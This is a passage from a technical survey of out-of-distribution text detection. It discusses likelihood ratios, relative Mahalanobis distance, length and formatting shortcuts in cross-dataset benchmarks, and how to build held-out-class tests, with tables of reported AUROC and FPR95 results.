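| Ratio, unigram noise | 0.936 | 42.2% | 0.940 | 27.0% |
| Ratio, uniroot noise | 0.964 | 20.1% | 0.927 | 35.2% |

The paper claims that the ratio always does better than plain likelihood, but its own table contradicts this. On ROSTD, all three noise types raised the error rate, and two lowered the AUROC. The third, uniroot, raised the AUROC by only about 0.01, and variation between runs can be larger than that. When Gangal and colleagues repeated the ROSTD test with coarser class labels, the AUROC with unigram noise moved from 0.936 to 0.949, although the scores don't use the labels.

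On SNIPS, the gain is large with every type of noise. This fits the derivation, since familiar and held-out requests in SNIPS come from the same source and so have much the same background, which cancels in the ratio. On ROSTD, some of the evidence that a request is unfamiliar probably lies in its style, which the ratio removes.

Noise can also remove too little meaning from the background model. Unigram replacement leaves the frequency of every word unchanged, so a word common in the familiar requests, such as "alarm", stays common in the corrupted text. The background model learns these frequencies, so the subtraction cancels part of the evidence about the topic. That might explain why unigram noise did worst on ROSTD, but the same noise did best on SNIPS, so an engineer can't tell in advance which noise will suit a new task.

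Gangal and colleagues got their best results by adding class labels. They trained a generative classifier, which models the text of each class separately, and used its overall likelihood to compute the ratio. With uniroot noise, this method reached an AUROC of 0.982 on ROSTD.

### A pre-trained model as the background

The pre-trained version of a fine-tuned large language model can serve as the background model. Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio of the two models' likelihoods with Llama 2 and Mistral in a 2025 conference paper. They justify the ratio differently from Ren and colleagues, arguing that the best ranking also depends on the density of unfamiliar texts. Because that density is unknown, they use the pre-trained model to approximate it, which assumes that unfamiliar inputs will be ordinary human language. Using plain likelihood amounts to assuming that the inputs are random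 strings.

The table gives AUROCs for the smaller Llama 2. In the far pairs, the unfamiliar text differs from the familiar text in both source and subject. In the near pairs, the unfamiliar requests fall outside the known classes of the same assistant.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Kind | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | far | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | far | 0.063 | 1.000 |
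| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | far | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD | other requests | near | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS | other requests | near | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | other requests | near | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Text messages | spam | spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| Enron emails | spam | spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |

The ratio improves detection on all the near and far pairs. It also corrects the failure with length, because both models give a short text a high probability. But the perfect far results show that the ratio does not cancel style. The pre-trained model was trained on many styles, so it gives a film-review snippet a much higher probability than a model fine-tuned on newsgroup messages does. In the invented example, the web model serves as the pre-trained model, and subtracting its score gives the tweet the lowest result of the three sentences, −10, although the tweet's topic is known.

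Two ratios with the same formula can therefore detect different things, depending on the background model. Training the background model on corrupted familiar text removes the familiar style from the comparison. With a broad background model, the ratio measures how much better a text fits the familiar collection than language in general, and a change in either style or topic can reduce that fit. Someone who wants to accept known topics in a new style would need the first kind of background model, even though the second has better results on these tests.

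The assumption about ordinary language fails for the text messages. Both models assign low probability to the deliberate misspellings in spam, so the subtraction cancels the signal that plain likelihood relies on. With the larger, 13-billion-parameter model, the ratio's AUROC fell to 0.810.

Short questions can cause a worse failure. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, with such problems as the familiar data and general yes/no questions as the unfamiliar data. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.130, so it usually ranked the mathematics problems as *more* unfamiliar. They then had the model answer each question and computed the ratio on the answer alone. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, for example, the model calculated the percentage of states that have them. Scoring the answers raised the AUROC to 0.614,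 still too low to be of much use. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the short questions, but on another set of everyday questions, the ratio computed on the questions themselves had an AUROC of 0.968, so length is probably not the only cause.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The same subtraction works on embeddings. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one Gaussian to each class, as before, and one more to all the familiar embeddings together, ignoring the labels. If $\text{MD}_k$ is the distance to class $k$ and $\text{MD}_0$ the distance to the overall Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

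$$\text{RMD}(x) = \min_k \big(\text{MD}_k(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)\big),$$

and a high value counts as unfamiliar. The log-density of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the Mahalanobis distance, so this is again a likelihood ratio. It needs no retraining, but it does need labels. With a single class the two Gaussians would be identical and every text would score zero.

Take one direction of the embedding space, with variance $\lambda$ inside each class and variance $b$ between the class centres, and suppose it is uncorrelated with the others. It contributes

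$$\frac{(z-\mu_k)^2}{\lambda} - \frac{(z-\mu_0)^2}{\lambda+b}.$$

In a style direction all classes have the same centre, so $b = 0$ and $\mu_k = \mu_0$, and the two terms cancel however far away the text lies. The earlier step of 0.5 with a variance of 0.01 now adds 25 − 25 = 0. If a meaning direction has a variance of 1 inside each class and centres at 3 and −3, then $b = 9$. A new text at 1, two units from the nearest centre, contributes 4 − 0.1 = 3.9, almost all of the original 4. A new text at 5 is also two units from the nearest centre but contributes only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The correction therefore keeps more of the signal from a new meaning that falls between the known classes than from one that falls beyond them.

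Subtraction also removes random variation. Ren and colleagues simulated two classes in 1,024 dimensions, centred at 1 and −1 in the first dimension and identical in all others, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The unfamiliar points were centred at 3 and −3. Their displacement adds $(2/0.25)^2 = 64$ to the ordinary distance, but that distance is summed over 1,024 dimensions and already varies by about 45 from point to point. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.831, while the relative version separated the groups perfectly.

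Their one text experiment, on CLINC150 with the encoder BERT, tests only new classes:

| BERT | Mahalanobis AUROC | Relative Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |

The correction helps a great deal before fine-tuning but not afterwards. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on class labels already removes most of the features that the classes share, which leaves little to subtract. They did not test text in which only the style changes, but the algebra implies that relative distance should detect it much less well than ordinary distance does.

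### Summaries and translations

Models that summarise or translate have no classes, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* adapts the relative distance by fitting one Gaussian to the familiar inputs and the background Gaussian to a broad sample of web text. This requires no labels. The summarisation model's familiar data were BBC news articles. The AUROCs below are for embeddings of the input.

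| Unfamiliar input | Kind | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | near | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | near | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Reddit stories | far | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Forum conversations | far | 0.977 | 0.997 |
| Chat dialogues | far | 0.995 | 0.999 |

"Near" means something different here than in the CLINC150 test. The near articles are news from other publishers, so they differ mainly in source, and the correction makes that difference easier to detect, again because the background is broad. If style has a variance of 0.01 in BBC articles but 1 on the web, and both have the same centre, a style step of 0.5 adds 25 − 0.25 = 24.75, so the subtraction cancels hardly any of the change.

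Another option is to train a simple classifier to tell embeddings of BBC articles from those of web pages, and use its output as the score. This reached 0.997 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, well above the relative distance. But the classifier gave near and far inputs largely overlapping scores, while the relative distance placed other news articles between BBC articles and conversations. The relative distance's ordering is more useful for a system that should still summarise news from another publisher.

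Both Gaussians can fit badly. *Rainproof (2022)*, a study of detectors for text generators, found that the embeddings of translation inputs form several clusters. The centre of a single Gaussian falls between these clusters, where there may be few familiar texts, and without class labels there is no obvious way to fit one Gaussian per cluster. Subtracting the second Gaussian's distance does not correct a poor fit in the first.

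In the translation experiments, the relative distance improved detection on eight of nine test sets, but on legal texts it lowered the AUROC from 0.511 to 0.389. When the background sentences came from a different web collection, the AUROC on legal texts fell to 0.269, while the other eight results changed by no more than about 0.05. Legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set. If they resemble the training data more than web text does, the subtraction makes them look especially familiar. Accepting them did no harm in this case, because the model translated them better than held-out sentences from its own training source, scoring 0.781 against 0.674 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality.

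## Dataset pairs that length and vocabulary give away

Many of the results so far come from cross-dataset pairs, in which one dataset supplies the familiar text and an unrelated one supplies the unfamiliar text. These pairs are easy to build because they need no new labels. But two datasets collected for different purposes usually differ in length, formatting and vocabulary as well as meaning, and a detector can do well by responding to any of these differences.

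### How the pairs spread

Most early work paired different datasets without distinguishing kinds of shift. Arora and colleagues, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trace this practice to Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline paper, whose set-up the early work copied. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied the same practice to pre-trained language models in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. A typical pair has sentiment reviews as familiar text and inference pairs as unfamiliar text.

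Later papers took specific datasets, as well as the general idea, from earlier ones. Chen and colleagues used SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups as their two familiar datasets because Zhou, Liu and Chen had done so in 2021. Uppaal and colleagues compared 20 Newsgroups with SST-2, RTE and IMDB, as did Zhang and colleagues, who used Llama 2.

A detector can separate many of these pairs by length. In Chen and colleagues' version, 20 Newsgroups messages average 289 tokens, while none of the six unfamiliar datasets averages more than 48. Pre-trained Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 0.01% on these pairs, in line with the near-perfect 20 Newsgroups results described earlier. When the familiar dataset was SST-2, which averages 19 tokens, five of the six unfamiliar datasets averaged between 10 and 48 tokens, and the average FPR95 rose to 35.79%.

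The 2026 paper *AP-OOD* still uses cross-dataset pairs, but different ones. It takes its summarisation pairs from *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, with BBC articles as familiar text. Mahalanobis distance accepted as familiar 0.17% of the chat dialogues and 2.43% of the Reddit stories, but 64.02% of the articles from 38 publications and 92.16% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. An average over the four sets therefore combines two that a simple method had almost solved with two that it had not. The new method improved most on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where its FPR95 was 12.88%, compared with 74.20% for the best earlier method. One paper can't show how common the older pairs still are, but it does show that researchers still reuse test sets from earlier papers. *AP-OOD* lists as a limitation that results on particular datasets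 may not indicate a general ability to detect unfamiliar text.

In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) criticised most earlier evaluations for relying on a single trained model. They repeated their tests with several checkpoints and random seeds, for more than 51,000 configurations. Such repetition shows how much a result depends on the training run, but it can't reveal a shortcut in the data, because every run can use the same shortcut.

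### Film reviews and toxic comments

IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews 19, so the pair is a worse test of background shift than it appears. Chen and colleagues built a second pair for background shift from two datasets for detecting toxic language, one of tweets and the other, Jigsaw, of Wikipedia comments. The table gives FPR95 for three scores, with average lengths in brackets.

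| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Mahalanobis, pre-trained | Nearest-neighbour, pre-trained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (19) | IMDB (230) | 0.01% | 0.00% | 64.65% |
| IMDB (230) | SST-2 (19) | 1.54% | 1.48% | 7.25% |
| Twitter (17) | Jigsaw (68) | 44.40% | 33.11% | 94.53% |
| Jigsaw (68) | Twitter (17) | 73.65% | 80.03% | 96.79% |

Background shift is therefore not always easy to detect. Both distances are nearly perfect on the film reviews but accept between a third and four fifths of the unfamiliar toxicity texts. Perplexity did well on most of the 2021 background pairs but is no better than guessing on the toxicity pairs, where guessing would accept 95% of the unfamiliar texts.

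Length is a likely reason for the contrast, but these four rows can't prove it. The toxicity datasets also differ in length, though by a factor of four instead of twelve, and average lengths don't show how much the two ranges overlap. Tweets and Wikipedia comments may be similar in other ways, such as being written quickly and informally. When Jigsaw is the familiar dataset, many tweets may look like ordinary short comments.

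Length may also confound the earlier evidence from IMDB and SST-2. When fine-tuning lowers a detector's AUROC on that pair, the encoder may have lost information about length more than about style. The held-out-class splits in the same study avoid this problem because their familiar and unfamiliar texts differ in average length by at most two tokens.

### A classifier that only counts words

Arora and colleagues checked how easily vocabulary separates each pair. They trained an oracle classifier, a logistic regression, on 80% of the test data, with labels for both groups, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its only input was a bag of words, a count of how often each word occurs in the text, regardless of order. The classifier can use the fact that one dataset often contains "movie" and another "restaurant". It can also use length, since the counts add up to the number of words.

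On the 12 background pairs, the oracle's AUROC ranged from 0.967 to 1.000. It was 0.996 on the DBPedia classes and only 0.720 on the news categories. Even on the 20 pairs of MNLI genres, which share a task and a set of labels, it never fell below 0.927.

A test can have a high oracle score without being flawed. DBPedia's new classes include plants and albums, so their texts often contain words such as "species" or "released". Those words are part of the new meaning, and a detector should respond to them. In the background pairs, the words that separate the groups should mostly reflect source and genre. The AUROC alone doesn't show which situation applies, so someone has to check which words the classifier relies on.

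A low oracle score is also hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues meant the oracle to estimate an upper bound on detection, but on the news categories the confidence score reached 0.789, well above the oracle's 0.720, without using any labelled unfamiliar stories. The confidence score comes from RoBERTa, which learned much about words and word order in pre-training. The oracle had to learn what each word indicates from the test data alone, and many informative words must be rare when the unfamiliar stories cover 36 categories. Its low score therefore shows that a simple word count doesn't solve the test, but it doesn't show that the two groups are inherently hard to separate.

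The edited film reviews also had a fairly low oracle score, at 0.775, probably because the editors changed so few words.

### Groups that differ but rank the wrong way

An oracle's high AUROC is evidence that two groups of text differ. A detector without labels must also rank the unfamiliar group as *more unfamiliar*, using a rule fixed before any unfamiliar text arrived. Researchers often treat evidence that the groups differ as evidence that a detector can do this.

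Two of the MNLI genres show the gap between the oracle and perplexity. With fiction as familiar text and articles from *Slate* as unfamiliar text, the oracle's AUROC was 0.927 and perplexity's was 0.816. When Arora and colleagues swapped the roles, the oracle's AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.942, but perplexity's fell to 0.606. The swap hardly affects the oracle, which learns from both groups, but it greatly affects perplexity because the baseline for normal text is now magazine articles instead of fiction.

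Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, makes the distinction exact. Let $A(s)$ be the AUROC of a score $s$ when high values count as unfamiliar. Reversing the score gives $A(-s) = 1 - A(s)$, so anyone free to choose the direction afterwards can reach

$$\max\{A(s),\, A(-s)\} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left|A(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

This quantity measures how well the score separates the groups, while $A(s)$ alone measures how well the detector works. On the antonym challenge set, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.973 and perplexity had one of 0.045. Reversing the perplexity score would raise its AUROC to 0.955, but the same reversal on HANS, another challenge set for the same classifier, would lower it from 0.983 to 0.017. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of text will arrive has no basis for choosing the direction.

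### Matching texts by length

Saghir tested both problems, length and direction, on four tasks, with one class of text treated as familiar and the other as unfamiliar. The unfamiliar texts were toxic conversations, attempts to get around a chatbot's restrictions (jailbreaks), hateful tweets, and spam text messages. The main language model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

The study's own detector uses nine features of a text's trajectory, which is how the model's internal representation of the text changes from layer to layer. Four describe how much the token vectors change direction between neighbouring layers, and a fifth measures this at one early layer. Two describe how the variation among tokens grows or shrinks across layers. The last two compare the outputs of the model's attention parts, which pass information between tokens, with those of its feed-forward parts,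 which process each token separately. The detector uses these nine features to compute a text's Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of 200 to 250 familiar texts. Saghir also adapted three published scores for comparison.

To control for length, Saghir pooled the familiar and unfamiliar texts, divided them into up to ten bins by number of tokens, and drew equal numbers of each kind from every bin that contained both. The length-matched result is the AUROC on the drawn texts, averaged over five random draws.

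Suppose there are 100 texts in each group, and a score that depends on nothing but length:

| Length | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Kept from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| medium | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| long | 5 | 60 | 5 |

If the score ranks longer texts as more unfamiliar and treats texts in the same bin as ties, its AUROC on all 200 texts is about 0.89. On the 30 texts kept from each group, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because the two groups have the same mix of lengths.

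AUROC falls almost as much in some of the real results. The table below gives each AUROC before and after matching. Its second column gives the average length of the unfamiliar texts relative to the familiar ones before matching.

| Unfamiliar texts | Relative length | D²HScore, adapted | CED, adapted | TV-Score, adapted | Trajectory distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 2.29 | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
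| Jailbreaks | 3.27 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.765 → 0.850 |
| Hateful tweets | 1.00 | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.561 → 0.573 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.379 → 0.395 |
| Spam | 2.34 | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.890 → 0.828 | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

When texts are matched for length, the adapted D²HScore detects spam barely better than chance, though it appears excellent without matching. On jailbreaks, matching lowers its result from 0.836 to slightly below chance. The score combines how widely the token vectors scatter within a layer with how far an average over the most important tokens moves between layers, and low values count as unfamiliar. An average over many tokens probably moves less than an average over few, so longer texts would look unfamiliar regardless of content. Matching changes all four scores much less on the hateful tweets, which are no longer than the others.

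Length can also hide a real difference. The adapted TV-Score, which measures how unevenly a text's distance from the familiar data changes between layers, rises from 0.528 to 0.805 on spam. The adapted CED score, which compares a text's distance with the distances of similar familiar texts, keeps most of its advantage on spam.

These results suggest that plain likelihood's success on text-message spam, which Zhang and colleagues linked to misspellings, may have had more to do with message length. Their score did not average over tokens, so likelihood fell as messages got longer. In Saghir's length-matched comparison, token-averaged likelihood under Qwen3 had an AUROC of only 0.298 on spam. The comparison between the two studies is rough because the models and their training differ.

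Matching on length discards texts whose lengths occur mostly in one group. For trajectory distance, only 30% of the usable spam-task texts remained, or 59 from each class. The matched result therefore applies only to text messages of lengths common to both classes. If spam in practice is longer than other messages, a detector that uses length will catch some of it, but only until spammers write shorter messages.

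### Informative features and backward distances

Matching the lengths didn't fix the trajectory distance on toxic conversations and hateful tweets, where its AUROC stayed below 0.5. Saghir therefore checked whether the nine features contained any useful information about these classes. A logistic regression, trained with labels on length-matched examples from both tasks, was tested against the distance score on held-out texts:

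| Unfamiliar texts | Labelled classifier | Distance from familiar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 0.656 | 0.457 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.644 | 0.444 |

Both methods used the same features and test texts. The features separate the classes to some extent, but distance ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the distance on the hateful tweets would give 0.556, still well below the classifier. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the direction in which a text differs from familiar ones, which a distance discards.

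One might expect the hateful tweets to lie closer to the familiar centre, but their own centre is farther from it than that of the other tweets. The explanation is their spread. For any group of texts with mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average squared distance from the familiar mean $\mu$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z-\mu)^\top P\,(z-\mu)\right] = (\nu-\mu)^\top P\,(\nu-\mu) + \operatorname{tr}(P\,C)$$

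Here $P$ is the inverse covariance of the familiar reference texts, apart from a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. The first part is the squared distance of the group's centre, and the second is the group's spread around that centre. The split follows from expanding the square around $\nu$ and requires no Gaussian assumption.

Suppose, in one dimension and without rescaling, that familiar texts have values with mean 0 and variance 4. Their average squared distance from the familiar mean is 0 + 4 = 4. A new group with mean 1 and variance 1 has an average squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2, so although its centre has shifted, its members are on average closer to the familiar centre than the familiar texts are. If both groups are Gaussian, ranking by value gives an AUROC of about 0.67 and ranking by distance gives about 0.41, close to the figures for the hateful tweets.

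On the held-out tweets, the centre part was 0.382 larger for the hateful group, but the spread part was 2.075 smaller. Both parts were larger for spam, so distance ranked it correctly.

To test whether spread was responsible, Saghir moved the unfamiliar points toward or away from their own centre until both groups had equal spread. In the one-dimensional example, raising the new group's variance from 1 to 4 increases the AUROC of distance to about 0.54. On the real features, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hateful tweets and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic conversations. For spam, equalising the spread removed a useful difference and lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The procedure needs the labels, so it can diagnose the problem but not fix it. It also changes the features directly, and no real text may produce the altered features.

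Length can affect spread without any change in meaning. If the tokens' values in some direction are independent with variance 1, an average over 19 tokens has a variance of 1/19, or about 0.05, and an average over 230 tokens has a variance of about 0.004. Averaged embeddings of long texts would then cluster more tightly than those of short ones. But the hateful tweets remained more tightly clustered after matching, so something other than length must be causing this. Saghir doesn't claim to know what it is.

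### How far the reversals extend

Saghir's single-author preprint covers only models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. The search that selected the nine features used labels from the same four tasks, although the low results for toxic conversations and hateful tweets persisted when each task's labels were excluded. The uncertainty range for the held-out toxic conversations is 0.374 to 0.540, which includes 0.5, so only the reversal on hateful tweets is clear in the held-out data. The benign and jailbreak prompts come from different collections, and matching their lengths doesn't remove that difference.

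Two further tests support the main finding. On Civil Comments, trajectory distance had an AUROC of 0.467 for toxic comments. The gap below 0.5 was small but statistically clear, though an earlier stage of the same test had been inconclusive. On ironic tweets, its AUROC was 0.435, while a classifier trained with labels reached 0.614. Nearest-neighbour distance on the same features did slightly worse, at 0.415, so the problem isn't specific to Mahalanobis distance.

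The trajectory features do not fully explain the poor results. On the held-out toxic conversations, nearest-neighbour distance on ordinary last-layer embeddings had an AUROC of 0.302. *Trust The Typical* likewise found that both distances ranked harmful text as more familiar on most of its benchmarks.

However, none of ten other evaluations was clearly reversed; five were above chance and five were inconclusive. Length also can't account for every success of embedding distance, because ordinary embeddings still detected some new classes quite well after Saghir matched the texts by number of words. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.904 when the familiar news was about world affairs and the unfamiliar news was about sport, and 0.921 on ROSTD, but only 0.638 on the HuffPost categories.

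### Auditing a dataset pair

A researcher can look for such shortcuts before testing any detector. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) did this for a different task, telling human-written scientific text from machine-written text. They trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, including document, sentence and word length, vocabulary variety, and the rates of punctuation, digits, capitals and line breaks. None of the features identifies a particular word. The classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997 across ten datasets.

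In the three datasets of abstracts from the arXiv preprint server, much of the signal came from how researchers had collected the texts. The human abstracts kept their original line breaks, about every 76 characters, while most of those written by language models had much longer lines. In two of the datasets, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones.

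For detectors of unfamiliar text, the same approach suggests four checks, in this order:

1. **Length alone.** Rank the texts by number of tokens and compute the AUROC. A value far from 0.5 in either direction means that length separates the groups. A value near 0.5 does not clear the pair. On one of the arXiv datasets, length had an AUROC of 0.503, while four formatting features together reached 0.997.

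2. **Formatting alone.** Train a classifier on features such as line breaks, repeated spaces, quotation marks and dashes, then standardise the formatting of both groups and run the check again. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy did this, the F1 score of the 27-feature classifier fell by 0.199 to 0.268 on the arXiv datasets and by at most 0.027 on the other seven. Partial fixes are easy to miss. A later arXiv dataset no longer had the difference in double spaces, but line breaks still appeared in 90.6% of its human texts and only 26.3% of its machine-written ones.

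3. **Bag of words.** Train the oracle on the standardised texts and read the words with the largest weights. Topic words are what one would expect if the unfamiliar texts belong to new classes. Function words, website names and stock phrases suggest that the classifier has learned to recognise the source. Clean formatting doesn't guarantee a clean result here. On three collections of abstracts, the formatting features had AUROCs of only 0.519 to 0.547, but a classifier based on word frequencies scored at least 0.99.

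4. **Matched subsets.** Draw equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar texts from each length bin and run the actual detector on them, without labels and with the direction of its score fixed in advance. Report the result before and after matching, along with the share of texts retained. A detector that does well only before matching probably depends on length, and one whose AUROC falls below 0.5 ranks the groups backwards even if the oracle separates them perfectly.

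The first three checks find shortcuts in the data, but a given detector may not use them. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, discard line breaks and repeated spaces, so a model that uses such a tokenizer can't respond to either. Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested whether detectors use layout by re-wrapping machine-written abstracts to match the human layout, without changing a word. On the arXiv datasets, this reversed 42% to 58% of one public detector's correct decisions, beyond the share that a control edit reversed. Another detector, RADAR, changed its average score by no more than 0.02.

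The same edit would also test a detector of unfamiliar text. If the detector rates a new story as much more familiar once the story has the line breaks and quotation marks of the training stories, it was responding partly to layout. No comparable edit exists for vocabulary, because replacing words can change what a text means.

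## Building tests in which only the meaning is new

A researcher can avoid many of the shortcuts in cross-dataset pairs by dividing one labelled dataset by class. The classifier trains on some classes, and the remaining classes supply the unfamiliar texts. This held-out-class split keeps the source constant, but it isolates a change of meaning only if the held-out classes really are new and have no style of their own.

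### Checking the class list

The first step is to choose a corpus with many classes, plenty of texts in each, and ideally a date and an outlet for every text. The second is to read the class list before dividing it. Four datasets that researchers often use for this purpose all need some care:

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Labels to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Category | HuffPost news items | 41 or 42, depending on the release | "Wellness" and "Healthy Living"; "Style" and "Style & Beauty" |
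| AG News | short news descriptions | 4 | "World" and "Business" |
| DBPedia | Wikipedia texts | 14 | "Artist", "Athlete" and "Office Holder" |
| CLINC150 | requests to a digital assistant | 150, in ten domains | "PTO balance" and "PTO used" (paid time off) |

News Category has the clearest near-duplicate categories. In the release with 41 categories, the five largest are Politics, Wellness, Entertainment, Travel, and Style & Beauty, so Arora and colleagues' split by frequency puts Healthy Living and Style on the unfamiliar side. A detector that accepts a Healthy Living story because it resembles the Wellness stories is working properly, but the test counts this as an error. Near-duplicate names can also mean that a website renamed a section, in which case the split would divide one subject by date.

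The damage is easy to estimate. Suppose a share $c$ of the "unfamiliar" texts has the same distribution as the familiar ones, and a detector has an AUROC of $A$ on the rest. The measured value is then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c.$$

If a fifth of the texts labelled unfamiliar are actually familiar ($c = 0.2$), even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.9. Its FPR95 is 19% because it correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled texts as familiar.

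AG News has four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The last three are defined by subject, while World is defined partly by geography. Li, Li and colleagues chose World as the unfamiliar class in *NLP-ADBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding anomalous texts, because its meaning differs from that of classes such as Sports and Technology. But both World items they print as typical anomalies are about stock markets, one in the United States and one in India. Business is one of the familiar classes, so it would be reasonable for a detector to accept both items.

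A single text can also belong to two classes. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), a study of virtual assistants, gives the example of a customer who wants to talk to an agent about a retirement account. The correct label is "agent", but "retirement account" is another class in the same dataset. If the researcher holds out "agent", the request counts as unfamiliar even though half of its content belongs to a known class.

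DBPedia's classes overlap less, and a related class can make a good test. Arora and colleagues used the first four classes by number as the familiar ones: companies, educational institutions, artists and athletes. Office holders are unfamiliar, so the detector has to distinguish a politician's biography from a painter's. This is difficult but fair, except when a person fits two classes, as the occasional athlete who went into politics does.

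Once researchers find an overlap, they can merge the two classes, keep both on the same side of the split, or remove one. Baran and colleagues merged the 42 HuffPost categories into 17, while Uppaal and colleagues kept similar categories together. One practical way to find possible overlaps is to train a classifier on all the classes, see which ones it confuses most often, and read a sample from each.

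Image researchers have found the same problem on a larger scale. *ClusterMine* (2025) cites an estimate that Places, a collection of scene photographs often used to test detection of unfamiliar images, overlaps in meaning with ImageNet by almost 60%. If that share of the Places images were wrongly labelled as unfamiliar, a detector that responded only to meaning could not exceed an AUROC of about 0.7. A detector that responded to photographic style could score higher, even though the test is meant to measure detection of new meaning.

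*ImageNet-OOD* builds a cleaner test using the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its labels. It removes every class that contains a known class or falls inside one. This is not enough, because the hierarchy has gaps and some classes, such as violins and violas, look alike in photographs. Selecting 637 classes by hand took 20 hours, and reviewing the images took another six. Text researchers usually have no such hierarchy, so they will probably have to do more of this work by reading.

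### Which classes to hold out

The next choice is how closely the held-out classes should resemble the known ones. A random draw is simple, but it often separates near-identical classes, holding out one and keeping the other as known. If each class has a 25% chance of being held out, a given pair is split this way 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the time. Random splits therefore need the overlap check as much as any others.

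*Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) used both approaches. In each of two CLINC150 domains, banking and credit cards, it held out five of the 15 request types, choosing ones similar in meaning to some of the ten that remained. From BANKING77, which has 77 types of banking request, it held out 27 at random. It also added requests from outside the domain, but it copied those for BANKING77 from CLINC150, so that part of the test is again a cross-dataset pair.

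CLINC150 also includes its own unfamiliar requests. The dataset's paper, *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), describes them as similar in style, and often in topic, to the supported ones. They don't come from held-out classes, so a researcher still has to check that no supported class covers them.

A class hierarchy lets test designers vary the difficulty in steps. One test could hold out a few types of banking request while keeping the others, and another could hold out the whole banking domain. The Semantic Shift Benchmark, an image benchmark from 2022, also grades new classes by how much they have in common with known ones. For text too, results on new classes are hard to interpret without knowing how close those classes were to the known ones.

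### Matching what remains

Texts from one source can still differ in style from class to class. Xiao and Fan treat one of the 20 newsgroups, the one for items for sale, as anomalous and the other 19 as normal. An advertisement with a price and a list of features looks different from a message in a discussion, whatever the item is. The researcher therefore has to match the two groups on at least four properties:

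1. **Length.** Draw equal numbers from each length bin, as Saghir did.
2. **Outlet.** Some corpora combine many publishers. One of the AG News stock-market items begins with the name of the news agency AFP, and if an agency supplies more of one class than another, its name gives the class away. The researcher can draw the same mix of outlets for both groups or delete such tags everywhere.
3. **Date.** Draw both groups from the same months. Otherwise new names and events in one group can make it look unfamiliar.
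4. **Format.** Clean both groups and the training data with the same program. *NLP-ADBench*, for example, removes web addresses and formatting tags, turns line breaks and repeated spaces into single spaces, and then deletes duplicates.

The surface checks from the previous section come next. If length or formatting alone still separates the groups, the matching has failed.

The last step is to repeat everything with other held-out classes. Holding out one AG News class allows only four splits, but there are 1,001 ways to choose four familiar classes from DBPedia's 14. A researcher can sample perhaps ten and report the range as well as the average. Running the same split several times is no substitute, because it measures how much results vary with the randomness of training but not with the choice of classes. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based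 Re-Classification* (2024) kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes and repeated each experiment five times, apparently with the same classes in every run.

### Near, far and distinct texts

Baran and colleagues built two kinds of test that show how much the choice of classes affects the results. In both, they fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa on the familiar data with five random seeds and compared eight detectors. The first kind compares familiar HuffPost headlines with the near and far groups described earlier and with a "distinct" group of texts in other languages. The table gives AUROCs.

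| Group | Unfamiliar texts | Confidence | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | headlines from ten other categories | 0.742 | 0.801 |
| Near | tweets on similar topics | 0.748 | 0.929 |
| Far | SST-2 film-review snippets | 0.842 | 0.964 |
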